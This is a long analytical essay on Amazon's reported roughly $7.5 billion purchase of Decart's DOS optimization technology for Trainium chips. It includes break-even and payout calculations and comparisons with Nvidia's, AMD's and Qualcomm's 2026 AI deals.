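Several analysts think Amazon bought Decart to win those customers. *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* (Peddie, 2026) describes the deal as targeting Nvidia's advantage with developers. Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist quoted by 陆, says DOS raises chip utilization and makes it easier to move models between chips, which would address a long-standing weakness in Amazon's software. He considers Nvidia to be Amazon's main competitor in chips because leaving CUDA is so expensive. Amazon's sentence about more customers using its chips is compatible with this, but it doesn't mention Nvidia or moving models.

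The time it takes to move models from Nvidia GPUs to Trainium affects a customer's decision. Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on Nvidia GPUs and could do the same work on Trainium for $14 million. Moving its models takes ten engineers, who cost $500,000 a year each.

| | Six-month move | Three-week move |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | $2.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Savings on chips in the rest of the first year | $3.0 million | $5.7 million |
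| Net gain in the first year | $0.5 million | $5.4 million |

If the move took six months, the company would probably stay with Nvidia, because even a short delay would wipe out the first year's gain. Decart says DOS cuts this kind of work from months to weeks. If that is true for ordinary customers, Amazon could win business without cutting its prices further.

TorchNeuron already made most existing code compatible with Trainium, so Amazon didn't need Decart for that. Decart would contribute what GeekRadar calls optimization, mostly after a customer has moved a model to Trainium and finds that it works but runs slower than it did on Nvidia's chips.

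This will matter more when Amazon starts selling Trainium outside its own data centers, which Jassy plans for the end of 2027. Peddie links the purchase to that plan. AWS can currently change the hardware, software and servers together, and its engineers can investigate a customer's problem on machines that Amazon controls. A company with Trainium chips in its own building would depend more on software that works well without help.

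Amazon is still buying Nvidia's chips by the million, so it is unlikely to be planning to replace them soon. DOS also runs on Nvidia GPUs, so Amazon could use it to get more out of both its own chips and Nvidia's. People who describe the deal as an attack on Nvidia overlook this benefit.

### More output from each chip

Amazon's first stated reason is better inference on its own systems. If DOS raises the chips' output by 3 percent, Amazon gains about as much capacity as it installs in 11 days, without waiting for more chips or buildings.

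Globes adds that Decart's software lets Amazon's processors produce more tokens per kilowatt of electricity. A data center has a fixed power supply, and getting a larger one can take years, so this gain may be worth more to Amazon than lower spending on chips. Globes gives no figure for it. The gain per kilowatt would usually be smaller than the gain per chip, because a chip that does more work uses more power. If a chip's output rose by 30 percent and its power use by 10 percent, Amazon would get 18 percent more tokens per kilowatt.

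### Lower costs for AWS customers

Amazon's other stated reason is to make AI cheaper and faster for its customers. Globes also expects Decart to lower those customers' costs and help Amazon attract more of them.

What the customer is buying determines whether Amazon or the customer gets the money. Suppose a Trainium server rents for $10 an hour and generates 10 million tokens an hour, and better software raises that output to 13 million.

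- If the customer rents the server, Amazon still receives $10. The customer's cost falls from $1 to 77 cents per million tokens. A customer with a fixed amount of work would even rent fewer hours, and Amazon would have to find someone else for the rest.
- If the customer buys tokens through Bedrock at $1 per million, Amazon's sales from the server rise from $10 to $13 an hour. Amazon can keep the difference, or cut the price to attract more work.

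Amazon could therefore profit most directly from DOS through Bedrock, although many of Bedrock's models belong to other companies, which presumably take a share of the sales. For rented servers, Amazon benefits only if lower costs bring in more business. Amazon's chips offer some precedent for that. They saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the earnings call, and customers were committing to far more of them.

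### Scarce engineers and rival buyers

Amazon is hiring Decart's researchers and engineers as well as buying the software, and at roughly 100 people the price comes to about $75 million each. Decart's team wrote fast kernels for Trainium, a chip new to them, within months. Amazon has not called engineers who can do this scarce, but other companies developing new chips clearly need them too. 陆 reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are all developing their own chips. Microsoft's Maia 200 is in production, and Meta reportedly plans to install a new chip in the first half of 2027.

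The team may also be useful to Amazon's chip designers. GeekRadar points out that the purchase would bring the engineers who dealt with Trainium's limits closer to the people designing the next chip. An engineer who has spent months working around a slow connection between two parts of a chip can judge how much a faster one would help. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027, so most of its design is probably settled, and Decart's engineers would have more influence on the chip after it.

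Keeping the team from rivals is the most speculative of the proposed reasons. The evidence for it is that other companies were interested in Decart. Nvidia had made an offer, Anthropic had negotiated for weeks, and in mid-August Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026) reported that SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius were also interested. The SpaceX report is doubtful, since Musk had dismissed it. According to Simply Wall St, Amazon was also considering a bid then, a month before Anthropic withdrew. If so, Amazon did not simply notice a bargain after the other talks had failed.

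Nvidia would have been the worst owner of Decart for Amazon, because it could have moved Decart's engineers from Trainium to its own chips. But Nvidia declined to return after Anthropic's withdrawal, and by October no other bidder was publicly known, so Amazon probably didn't need to pay $7 billion just to block a rival purchase. It may have worried that if Decart remained without a buyer, it could raise more money or sell itself to someone else the following year.

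### Amazon's position as an investor in Anthropic

Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which had just declined to buy Decart. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments, more than the reported price of Decart. The gain was an increase in the investments' estimated value, and Amazon did not receive it in cash.

Although Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, it may not have known what Anthropic had found during due diligence on Decart. A prospective buyer normally signs a confidentiality agreement before it sees a company's code and accounts, and no report suggests that Anthropic passed anything on. Amazon had its own evidence, because it had worked with Decart since 2025 and could measure how Decart's software performed on Trainium.

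Amazon could also use Decart's work more widely than Anthropic could. Anthropic would have used DOS mainly to run Claude, which its own engineers had already spent several years optimizing. Amazon can use it for Bedrock, its own models and every other Trainium customer, many of whom have nobody who can write a kernel. An improvement too small to be worth $6 billion to Anthropic could therefore still be worth $7.5 billion to Amazon. A dispute like the reported one over moving the team to San Francisco was also less likely with Amazon, whose chip division began as an Israeli startup.

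Anthropic may still benefit from Amazon's purchase, because Claude could run faster on Trainium if Decart's engineers improve the chip's compiler. Amazon would gain from this as Anthropic's shareholder and supplier. It has reason to keep Anthropic satisfied, because Claude is also available on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Anthropic could send more of its work there.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is therefore a reasonable additional motive, but no source reports that it influenced the decision.

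### A break-even calculation

The simplest way to judge the price is to ask how much computing cost Decart would have to save. Spread evenly over the five years for which the founders have reportedly agreed to stay, $7.5 billion is $1.5 billion a year. If Amazon spent $50 billion a year on computing that DOS could improve, it would need to save

$1.5 billion ÷ $50 billion = 3 percent

The $50 billion is an assumption. The nearest real figure comes from Amazon's third-quarter results, in which AWS had sales of $46.0 billion and operating income of $17.8 billion. Its operating expenses were therefore $28.2 billion, or about $113 billion at an annual rate. Saving 1.3 percent of that would cover $1.5 billion.

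That is too generous to Decart, since AWS's costs include salaries, marketing, storage and ordinary processors, and DOS would do little to reduce those. Amazon's results don't show what share of AWS's costs comes from AI chips, so the table uses several possible shares.

| Share of AWS's costs that DOS could affect | Yearly cost | Saving needed | Extra output per chip needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $113 billion | 1.3% | 1.3% |
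| Half | $56 billion | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| A quarter | $28 billion | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| A tenth | $11 billion | 13.3% | 15.3% |

The last column is slightly higher because a chip that does 15.3 percent more work lets Amazon do the same work with 13.3 percent fewer chips.

Decart advertises gains much larger than even the 5.6 percent in the third row, but it doesn't name the baseline it measured them against. Amazon, like Anthropic, needs an improvement over the software it already has. Tuning that makes a badly written kernel ten times faster may make one that Annapurna's engineers have worked on for a year only 2 percent faster.

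The required percentage should fall over time if AWS grows as Jassy expects. If costs rise by 40 percent a year along with sales, the $113 billion becomes about $221 billion after two years, and a saving of 0.7 percent would be enough. Including interest raises the percentage. If Amazon paid everything at once and wanted an 8 percent return, it would need about $1.9 billion a year instead of $1.5 billion, which raises the 3 percent in the first example to 3.8 percent. Amazon will reportedly pay part of the price over several years, so the real figure would be between the two. The calculation also leaves out the engineers' salaries.

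If 100,000 of Amazon's chips did 3 percent more work, the additional output would equal that of 3,000 more chips. Amazon would benefit financially only if it sold that output or bought fewer chips in its next order, because it has already paid for the chips and the building, and its electricity bill might even rise.

In late 2026 Amazon was well placed to do either, because customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it, and Amazon planned to spend even more in 2027. If demand weakened, the same 3 percent would leave Amazon with more idle chips, and DOS would save it very little until the next round of purchases.

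The calculation also assumes that Amazon receives the whole benefit. When customers rent servers by the hour, they receive some or most of it. If Amazon kept only half, it would need twice the improvement, or about 11 percent more output per chip in the third row. That is still possible, but no longer easy, because good engineers already work on the software.

### Amazon's own compiler and kernel engineers

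AWS already had its own compiler, kernel language and engineers for Trainium. Odyssey successfully trained models on the chip, which suggests that AWS's tools can produce good results without Decart.

A supporter of the deal could reply that Amazon knew all this better than anyone. Its engineers had worked alongside Decart's for more than a year and could compare the results with their own. Bshara, who reportedly led the talks, runs the division that would otherwise have to do the work, so he would have little reason to spend billions on something his own staff could already do.

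This is fairly good evidence that Amazon saw something useful in Decart, but much weaker evidence that the price was justified. A chip division short of skilled people may badly want 100 more and still overpay for them. CTech wrote in December 2025 that industry observers considered Trainium's hardware strong but thought Amazon still trailed Nvidia in software because of CUDA. Amazon's management seems to have thought its existing teams were not closing that gap quickly enough.

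### Kernels written by AI

AI systems could make Decart's skill at tuning kernels much cheaper before the five years are over. The work suits an AI agent unusually well because a computer can grade every attempt by running the new kernel, comparing its output with the old one's, and timing both. The agent can then try thousands of times without an engineer judging the results.

Megakernels used to be a partial exception, because a mistake in the order of their steps can stay hidden in testing. The checker in *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) removes part of this difficulty, since an agent can propose risky designs and leave the checker to reject the faulty ones. Nvidia's engineers showed in 2026 that the best number of megakernels differs from model to model, and agents could take over the search for it by testing all the options overnight.

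If agents can soon write kernels nearly as fast as Decart's, Amazon will have bought a lead of perhaps two years. To recover $7.5 billion in that time, it would have to save $3.75 billion a year, or 7.5 percent of the assumed $50 billion. If the benefit instead lasted all five years but halved every year, Amazon would need to save 7.7 percent in the first year.

There are some good replies. An agent needs a reliable test and a fast way to predict how a design will perform. Decart has built models of chips that are accurate to the clock cycle, which could let an agent discard most bad designs without using a real chip. There is also much less public code for Trainium than for CUDA, so AI systems have had fewer examples to learn from. And choosing what to optimize is harder to automate than the tuning. Sometimes the best solution is to redesign the AI model, as Decart does with its own, and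 an agent told only to speed up the kernel would not consider that.

These replies are better reasons to hire Decart's engineers than to pay $75 million for each of them. Annapurna's existing engineers can use the same agents, and so can Google's and Nvidia's. The deal makes most sense if Decart's team can improve Trainium quickly, while Amazon is installing chips at a record rate and before good automatic tuning is available to everyone. The team could well do that, but most of the value would have to come in the first year or two.

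### Results on video and the needs of language models

Decart's best-known results on Trainium were for live video, but Amazon's largest customers run language models. GeekRadar considers the video figures a poor basis for estimating the cost of an unrelated inference job.

Savings on video alone would probably not pay for the deal. If live video and similar work made up 5 percent of the $50 billion in computing costs, a share that is likely too high for 2026, and Decart raised output there by 50 percent, Amazon would save about $830 million a year. That is a little over half of what it needs. To cover the rest, Decart would have to cut the other computing costs by 1.4 percent.

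That is a small gain. Decart does have some experience with language models, since its Cogito service runs them on both Trainium and Nvidia chips. Skills such as measuring a chip, finding where it stalls and fusing operations also carry over from video, even when a particular kernel doesn't.

Demand may also shift toward work that needs fast responses, which Decart knows best. Amazon promotes Trainium for robots, which need an answer within a fraction of a second, and Neura Robotics has chosen the chip. AI agents also benefit from short delays, because when an agent takes 50 steps to finish a task, the user has to wait for each one. But it is still too early to base much of the price on robots. For the next few years, the return depends mainly on language models, the area with the least public evidence about Decart.

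### The loss of a neutral supplier

DOS was attractive partly because Decart didn't sell chips. A company could use DOS to compare Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's hardware and move to whichever was cheapest. Once Amazon owns DOS, Google has little reason to help it run well on TPUs, and other cloud providers may not want to show Amazon how their systems work.

This would reduce the income from licenses, but that income was probably never the reason for the price. The only public indication of its size is the "tens of millions of dollars" that the Technion mentioned in 2025. Even $90 million a year would repay only 6 percent of the $1.5 billion each year. Amazon would also keep the part of DOS that supports Nvidia's GPUs, since it has so many of them. The part for TPUs would be much less useful to Amazon, and losing it would mainly hurt Google and Decart's other customers.

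Buying Decart also has a drawback for Amazon, because customers who worry about depending on one supplier may trust DOS less than they did before. Software that makes it easy to move to Trainium can also make it easy to leave, and cautious customers are more willing to try a new chip when they know they can go back. An independent Decart could credibly offer to support moves in both directions, but Amazon has very little interest in helping customers leave.

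## Nvidia's talks with Reflection AI and other deals of autumn 2026

On October 10, 2026, the day before the Wall Street Journal's story on Decart, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy the startup Reflection AI or invest more in it. Between June and November, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Amazon, which all design AI chips, each agreed to buy a young AI company or its main technology.

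### Nvidia and Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection in 2024 to automate software development. On October 5, 2026, the company released its first model, Beam, which writes code and carries out tasks as an agent. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produces) and run it on their own hardware.

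People with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that discussions were at an early stage but could produce an agreement within weeks, according to Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (2026). They said Nvidia could hire Reflection's staff and license its technology, supply it with more chips, or raise its stake. Bloomberg's source said the two sides had not agreed terms and mentioned only further investment and computing power, so a purchase is the least certain part of the reports. Reflection declined to comment and Nvidia did not immediately respond, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026).

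Neither account gives a price. The closest figure is from April, when Laskin told CNBC that Reflection was raising money at a valuation of $25 billion before the new investment. It is unclear whether investors agreed to that valuation. If they did, buying the whole company would cost Nvidia more than three times what Amazon is reportedly paying for part of Decart.

Nvidia had already invested $800 million in Reflection AI. In August, 新浪财经's *英伟达向Reflection AI投资8亿美元，并推动其成长* (2026) reported that Nvidia had pushed the startup to become the American leader in open models, but that almost a year later the startup had not released one. Reflection released its first open model five days before news of the talks came out.

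Reflection needs a lot of computing power. In June it agreed to pay SpaceX about $150 million a month, and in July it signed a contract with the cloud company Nebius that is worth over $1 billion and includes Nvidia's newest chips, according to 中财网's *Reflection签超10亿美元算力大单 锁定英伟达最新芯片* (2026). Nvidia's $800 million would cover the SpaceX payments for just over five months. So Reflection had good reason to ask Nvidia for money or chips even if neither side wanted a takeover.

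In an acqui-hire, Nvidia would hire the staff and license the technology without buying the company, which could spare it a lengthy regulatory review. That route had become riskier by October. The New York Times reported in September that the US Justice Department was investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with the chip startup Groq, whose chief executive and chief operating officer had joined Nvidia. Investigators wanted to know whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. An Nvidia spokesman told the newspaper that the deal showed "the American system working as designed".

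Neither Nvidia nor Reflection appears to have announced an agreement by early December, although the Financial Times had thought one possible within weeks.

### Why Nvidia would want open-weight models

The developer of a closed model decides where it runs and on which chips. With an open-weight model, every company that downloads it has to find its own chips, and many will buy or rent Nvidia's. Nvidia can afford to give a model away if enough people then pay for hardware to run it.

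Open models could also make Nvidia less dependent on its largest customers. Large cloud companies still account for much of its growth, and Nvidia now bundles equipment and services with its chips to attract other kinds of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026). A hospital or university that downloads Beam is very unlikely to design its own AI chips, as Amazon and Google do.

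Whether this justifies a purchase depends on how many extra chips Nvidia would sell. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making the chips (an assumed figure), the $800 million investment would pay for itself with about $1.1 billion of extra sales, and a $25 billion purchase with about $36 billion. These figures exclude the value of the Reflection shares.

The sales also have to be ones Nvidia would not have made without Beam. DeepSeek and Kimi, the Chinese open models that Reflection competes with, can create demand for Nvidia's chips too, and a company that switches from one of them to Beam may keep using the same GPUs. Nvidia gains most from customers who would not run a Chinese model at all. There may be plenty of these customers, and the Trump administration hopes Reflection will rival the Chinese models, but these customers are a much smaller group than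 everyone who might download Beam.

Nvidia benefits from almost any successful model because it has such a large share of the AI chip market. If a popular new model leads customers to spend another $1 billion on AI chips, a company with 80 percent of the market can expect about $800 million of it, and one with 5 percent can expect only $50 million. (These shares are invented.) Amazon, with its smaller share, has more to gain from making existing models run well on Trainium, which is what Decart's software does. Nvidia needs that kind of help less because so much AI software already relies on CUDA, though it also made an offer for Decart.

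### AMD's purchase of World Labs

AMD, the second-largest maker of AI accelerators, announced on September 28 that it would buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, entirely in shares (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, Fortune, 2026). It is AMD's second-largest acquisition, according to *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* (Lilly, 2026). The companies expected to close the deal by the end of the year, and Evertiq reported on November 17 that it had closed (*AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*, 2026).

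World Labs builds world models that generate and reconstruct three-dimensional environments, for uses such as training robots. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, led the company. Two decades ago she created ImageNet, a huge database of labelled pictures that helped make modern AI possible. She is now AMD's chief scientist and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su.

Su's main explanation was that AMD will design better systems if it understands how people build and use AI models. She also wants to offer customers more models, both open and proprietary. Li said World Labs' need for computing power had grown, and that the company had begun working with AMD in 2025 to speed up training and inference on AMD's GPUs. Decart and Amazon began a similar partnership that year. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* explains that AMD was already a shareholder, having first invested in World Labs'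 Series B funding round.

World Labs had about 70 employees and cost roughly $117 million per employee, compared with $75 million for Decart. AMD could easily afford the price because its shares had nearly tripled in 2026 and the company was worth about $1 trillion. The $8.2 billion in new shares equaled around 0.8 percent of the company's value. At January's share price, the purchase would have required shares worth almost 2.5 percent.

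Huxiu argues that the sale set a reference price for companies whose world models produce visible scenes, and that this may have led Decart to expect less from Oasis. By then World Labs had tried most of the obvious directions for such models, including games, film effects and robotics. The argument is somewhat strained because $8.2 billion for 70 people is not a discouraging price, and is more than Amazon is reportedly paying for Decart's software and team without the world models.

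### Hugging Face and Modular

Nvidia's biggest purchase of the season was Hugging Face, the website where developers share AI models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), gave the price as exactly $12,930,300,000. The figure is apparently a joke, since 129303 is the number of the hugging-face emoji in Unicode, the standard list of characters. The first two or three digits may well have come from a forecast of profits, but the exact figure would not have come from a forecast alone.

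Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Huang promised that developers would not have to use Nvidia's chips and that the site would keep supporting other makers' hardware. He also wrote that one of the founders had approached him about the company's future.

Qualcomm's purchase of Modular is closer to the Decart deal. Qualcomm, best known for smartphone chips, is trying to break into data centers. Modular's software lets developers run AI models on different processors without writing separate code for each, according to The US News' *Qualcomm buys Modular to challenge Nvidia’s AI software edge*. ANI's *Qualcomm Acquires AI Software Firm Modular for $4B* (2026) valued the deal at about $3.9 billion, based on up to 19.2 million new Qualcomm shares. Qualcomm announced the purchase on June 24 and had completed it by July 30, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Qualcomm completes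 Modular acquisition to expand AI software platform*.

| Buyer | Target | Price | Last private valuation | Disclosed revenue | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | Modular | about $3.9 billion, in shares | — | — | company with software for many kinds of chip |
| Nvidia | Hugging Face | $12.93 billion | — | — | company with the main website for open models |
| AMD | World Labs | $8.2 billion, in shares | about $1 billion in late 2024, before later funding | — | company with world models and researchers |
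| Nvidia (talks only) | Reflection AI | none reported | $25 billion sought in April 2026 | — | undecided |
| Amazon | Decart | about $7.5 billion, unconfirmed | nearly $4 billion in May 2026 | none | optimization software and team |

The revenue column is the most worrying. Huang's announcement gives the numbers of users, models and datasets but no sales figures, and the reports on World Labs give the amount it raised but not its revenue. Decart's price was nearly double a recent valuation, but the other rows offer no good comparison for judging whether that was generous. World Labs' valuation of about $1 billion dates from before it had released a product.

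Qualcomm's purchase of Modular is probably the best guide to Decart's price, because Modular and Decart both sell software that makes it easier to use chips other than Nvidia's. Amazon is reportedly paying almost twice as much as Qualcomm did, but it runs far more AI chips than Qualcomm, a newcomer to data centers, so the same percentage improvement is worth more to it.

### Chip strategy or easy money

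One explanation for these deals is that chip companies were buying the software and models that create demand for their chips. The choice of targets supports this. Qualcomm and Amazon, which both compete against CUDA, bought software that helps models run on other chips. Nvidia, which already had CUDA, bought the site where developers find open models and held talks with a company that makes them. AMD and Amazon both chose startups that had spent months optimizing models for their hardware. Companies that merely had money to spend probably would not have chosen so consistently.

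But "creating demand" describes some of the purchases better than others. Nvidia was already benefiting from the open models on Hugging Face without owning the site, so it must have expected something more for $12.9 billion. Su talked mostly about designing better hardware. Decart's software lets customers do the same work with fewer chips, which could reduce demand if Amazon did not have customers waiting for capacity.

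The other explanation is that money was plentiful and the timing was a coincidence. AMD and Qualcomm paid in shares, and AMD's had risen greatly in value during the year. Private investors were also spending freely. Huxiu reports that AMI, a world-model company founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, raised $1 billion in the first half of 2026, and that two other world-model companies, General Intuition and Embo, each announced more than $100 million in funding in the second half.

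The sellers also had their own reasons. A founder of Hugging Face approached Huang, World Labs needed computing power, and Decart had just lost a deal with Anthropic. Anthropic's bid is good evidence that selling chips was not the buyers' only motive, since Anthropic had no chips to sell and wanted Decart's software to cut the cost of running Claude.

The one-day gap between the Reflection and Decart reports is very weak evidence that the deals were connected. If five such stories appeared at random over the 22 weeks from June 24 to November 23, at least two would fall in the same week about 39 percent of the time. The dates also depend on when sources spoke to reporters. Nvidia had backed Reflection for about a year, and Amazon was reportedly considering Decart in August, so neither company's interest began that weekend. The only reported link between Amazon's timing and a rival's deal is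 the unconfirmed claim in Globes about Nvidia and AMD.

The need for software and models probably explains what the companies bought, and the strong market explains much of the price. Five deals are too few to show how much each factor mattered, especially since the table covers only chip designers and doesn't show whether they were buying more than other technology companies.

Easy money is a weaker explanation for Amazon than for AMD, because Amazon's capital spending already exceeded its operating cash flow and Globes expected Amazon to pay for Decart partly in cash.

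## The November 23 agreement

Amazon announced on Monday, November 23, that it had signed an agreement to buy the technology behind DOS. Dean Leitersdorf, Moshe Shalev and Orian Leitersdorf are to join Amazon with their researchers and engineers. 日本時事新聞's *アマゾン、AI新興Decartの最適化技術を買い取りへ 共同創業者3人と研究陣も移籍* (2026) noted that Amazon did not give a price or completion date. The purchase is subject to the usual closing conditions, including regulatory approval, according to Anadolu.

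Amazon said its work with Decart on Trainium had already delivered strong performance results, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon signs deal reportedly worth $7.5 billion for Decart technology* (2026). The coverage of the announcement contains no new measurements to support this claim.

Peter DeSantis, who now runs Amazon's work on AI models, custom chips and quantum computing, said, "Every leap forward in AI starts with getting more out of every chip." He expected the benefits to include better training and reinforcement learning as well as faster inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating those attempts is inference, so software that speeds up inference can also shorten this training.

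Dean Leitersdorf said that joining Amazon "gives our team the scale, the customers, and the infrastructure" to pursue its mission faster, Dina reported. Fifteen months earlier, he had wanted to build a trillion-dollar company around a consumer app.

### The reported terms

Amazon has confirmed very little beyond the outline.

| Term | Source | Confirmed by Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys the technology behind DOS | Amazon's statement | yes |
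| Three founders, researchers and engineers join Amazon | Amazon's statement | yes |
| Price of about $7.5 billion | one unnamed person, to Bloomberg | no |
| Decart's AI models left out | the same person | no |
| Purchase made through Annapurna Labs | Globes | no |
| Payment in shares, dependent on targets over five years | Globes | no |
| Founders stay for five years | Globes | no |
| Founders promise not to start a competing business | Calcalist | no |

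The price is often repeated but not firmly established. Dina attributes Bloomberg's figure to one person, while Deutscher refers to "sources". Globes put the price at more than $7.5 billion but gave no exact figure.

Globes's descriptions of the payment are also hard to reconcile. On November 19 Globes expected cash and stock, but on November 23 it reported that the deal was structured in shares. The second article then estimates the founders' tax as if Amazon were paying entirely in cash, and treats shares as something the founders might choose for part of the money. Amazon may be paying the investors in cash and the founders mostly in shares, which would make sense because the investors want to get their money out and Amazon wants the founders to stay, but no report describes such a split.

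Paying in shares would suit Amazon, whose capital spending already exceeds the cash from its operations. It could keep the cash for data centers, and its existing shareholders would bear the cost through a very small dilution of their stakes.

According to Globes, the negotiations took two months, so they would have started in late September, about two weeks after Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had withdrawn. Amazon may have been interested earlier, but it apparently began serious talks only when Decart had no other known bidder.

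### What the founders would receive

The three founders own about 64 percent of Decart, so their share of the $7.5 billion would be about $4.8 billion. Globes gives the same total but an average of $1.5 billion per founder, although $4.8 billion divided by three is $1.6 billion. Employees own about 6 percent, worth about $450 million, which leaves roughly $2.25 billion for the investors. They have put in about $453 million, so they would get back around five times their money.

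Globes estimates that tax would take up to 5.5 billion shekels of this, assuming a 30 percent capital gains tax and a 5 percent surtax. At 35 percent, the founders would owe $1.68 billion and keep $3.12 billion, or about $1.04 billion each. Globes's claim that the deal will create three new billionaires therefore holds narrowly even after tax.

That calculation applies to the sale of a whole company, where the buyer pays the shareholders. In an asset purchase, the buyer normally pays the company, which may owe tax on its gain before it can distribute the money to shareholders. If the company's tax were 20 percent, the $7.5 billion would fall to $6 billion. The founders' 64 percent would be $3.84 billion, and they would each keep about $830 million after their own tax.

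Without the contract, $4.8 billion is only a reasonable starting estimate of the founders' proceeds, and the real figure could be higher or lower. Amazon might give some of the $7.5 billion directly to the founders and engineers as shares that they earn by staying, in which case that money would not be divided according to ownership percentages. Israel's tax authority might also treat such payments as wages, which can be taxed at a higher rate than capital gains.

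### Five years of conditional payments

Globes reports that the founders will get most of their money in the later years and must stay all five years to collect the full amount. It calls that term exceptionally long for a deal of this kind. Founders who sell a company usually leave once their commitment ends.

Delay and risk both reduce what a payment is worth now:

value today = payment × probability of receiving it ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years

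The schedule is not public. Suppose the founders receive 10 percent of their $4.8 billion after each of the first two years, 20 percent after the third, and 30 percent after each of the last two. With an interest rate of 8 percent and no risk of missing a payment, the values would be:

| End of year | Payment | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.48 billion | $0.44 billion |
| 2 | $0.48 billion | $0.41 billion |
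| 3 | $0.96 billion | $0.76 billion |
| 4 | $1.44 billion | $1.06 billion |
| 5 | $1.44 billion | $0.98 billion |
| Total | $4.8 billion | about $3.7 billion |

If the founders had an 80 percent chance of receiving each of the last two payments, the total would fall to about $3.2 billion. A founder who left after two years would collect $320 million of an expected $1.6 billion.

The table assumes that Amazon owes fixed sums in dollars. If it has instead promised a fixed number of shares, the founders don't lose 8 percent a year by waiting, because the shares can rise in the meantime. A share due in five years is worth roughly the price of a share today, as long as Amazon pays no dividend and the founder is certain to receive it. But the founders couldn't sell before delivery, so they would be exposed to changes in the share price. If it fell by 30 percent in that time, their $4.8 billion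 would become $3.36 billion, and a rise of 50 percent would make it $7.2 billion.

The targets give Amazon some protection, but how much depends on what they are, and none of the reports describes them. A target for Trainium's speed could save Amazon money if Decart's methods added little to Amazon's own. A target for the number of engineers who stay would protect Amazon only against losing the team.

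If much of the $7.5 billion is tied to employment, Amazon could report a far smaller purchase price without contradicting Bloomberg. US accounting rules generally treat money that a seller would forfeit by leaving as pay for future work, which the buyer records as an expense over the years in which the seller earns it.

### Buying technology instead of a company

Amazon is buying selected assets from Decart and offering jobs to its employees. In an outright acquisition, Amazon would buy Decart's shares, and the company would continue under its new owner.

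| | Purchase of the whole company | Asset purchase with hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | sell their shares to the buyer | keep their shares in the old company, which can pass on the money it receives |
| Staff | usually keep their jobs at the same legal employer | need new jobs with the buyer, or stay behind |
| Contracts | usually stay in force, though some let the other party leave after a change of owner | stay with the old company unless the parties transfer them, often with the customer's consent |
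| Liabilities | come with the company, including unknown ones | mostly stay with the old company, apart from those the buyer agrees to take |

Decart's investors will therefore still own part of a company after the sale, and what they receive depends on how that company distributes the money. It can pay a dividend, buy back shares, or close down and hand out what is left. Startup investors often have the right to get their original money back first, but that right should matter little with billions coming in. Shareholders usually have to approve a sale this large. The founders could win an ordinary vote alone, though investors often negotiate a separate veto.

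Whether Amazon offers Decart's employees jobs seems to depend on the work they do. Amazon mentioned researchers and engineers, but it is unclear whether it will offer jobs to Decart's sales, office management and finance staff.

Decart's DOS contracts with cloud providers, AI labs and others may be harder to divide. If a contract moves to Amazon, the customer will depend on a competitor or supplier for software that runs inside its systems. If the contract stays with Decart, Decart will need somebody who can maintain the software and Amazon's permission to keep supplying it.

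Decart also needs such permission because, according to Deutscher, it used DOS to develop its latest Lucy model. If Decart sold DOS without keeping a license, it could be unable to run Lucy at a useful speed, even though it would still own the model. The contract presumably covers this, but the public reports don't mention a license.

An asset purchase also lets Amazon avoid taking on Decart's old debts and legal disputes. But a court can sometimes hold a buyer responsible for them if the buyer has in effect taken over the whole business. No report says that Decart faces a claim Amazon wanted to avoid.

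### Adept and other precedents

Amazon had previously hired most of a startup's staff without buying the company. In June 2024 it recruited David Luan, the chief executive of Adept, which built AI agents that operate ordinary software, along with four other co-founders. AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Top Execs from AGI Startup Adept* (2024) reported that "a few other employees" were joining them and that about 20 people would remain at Adept. But according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, Amazon hired two-thirds of the staff. If both figures are right, Adept had about 60 employees and Amazon hired about 40 of them.

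Amazon licensed Adept's agent technology, models and some datasets rather than buying them, according to an internal memo reproduced in Maginative's *Amazon Hires Adept AI Founders, Licenses Their Tech*. The license was non-exclusive, so Adept could keep using the technology and license it to others. Adept, which had raised over $410 million at a valuation above $1 billion, continued as an independent company under Zach Brock, formerly its head of engineering. The amount Amazon paid is not public.

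Two months later, Amazon did the same with Covariant, a maker of AI for warehouse robots. It hired three founders and about a quarter of the employees, took a non-exclusive license to the models, and left the company running, as GeekWire's *Amazon hires Covariant founders* reported.

The Decart agreement treats people much as these deals did, but it goes much further because Amazon is buying the technology behind DOS outright. Adept's remaining staff could still work with its models, whereas Decart is giving up the product that probably brought in most of its income.

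Amazon also buys whole AI and software companies. In August 2026 it signed an agreement to acquire DuckLabs, the Amsterdam company behind the database DuckDB, after two years of working together. The team will join AWS, and DuckDB's two creators will continue to lead it. Amazon had also worked with Decart for over a year, so familiarity doesn't explain why it structured that deal differently.

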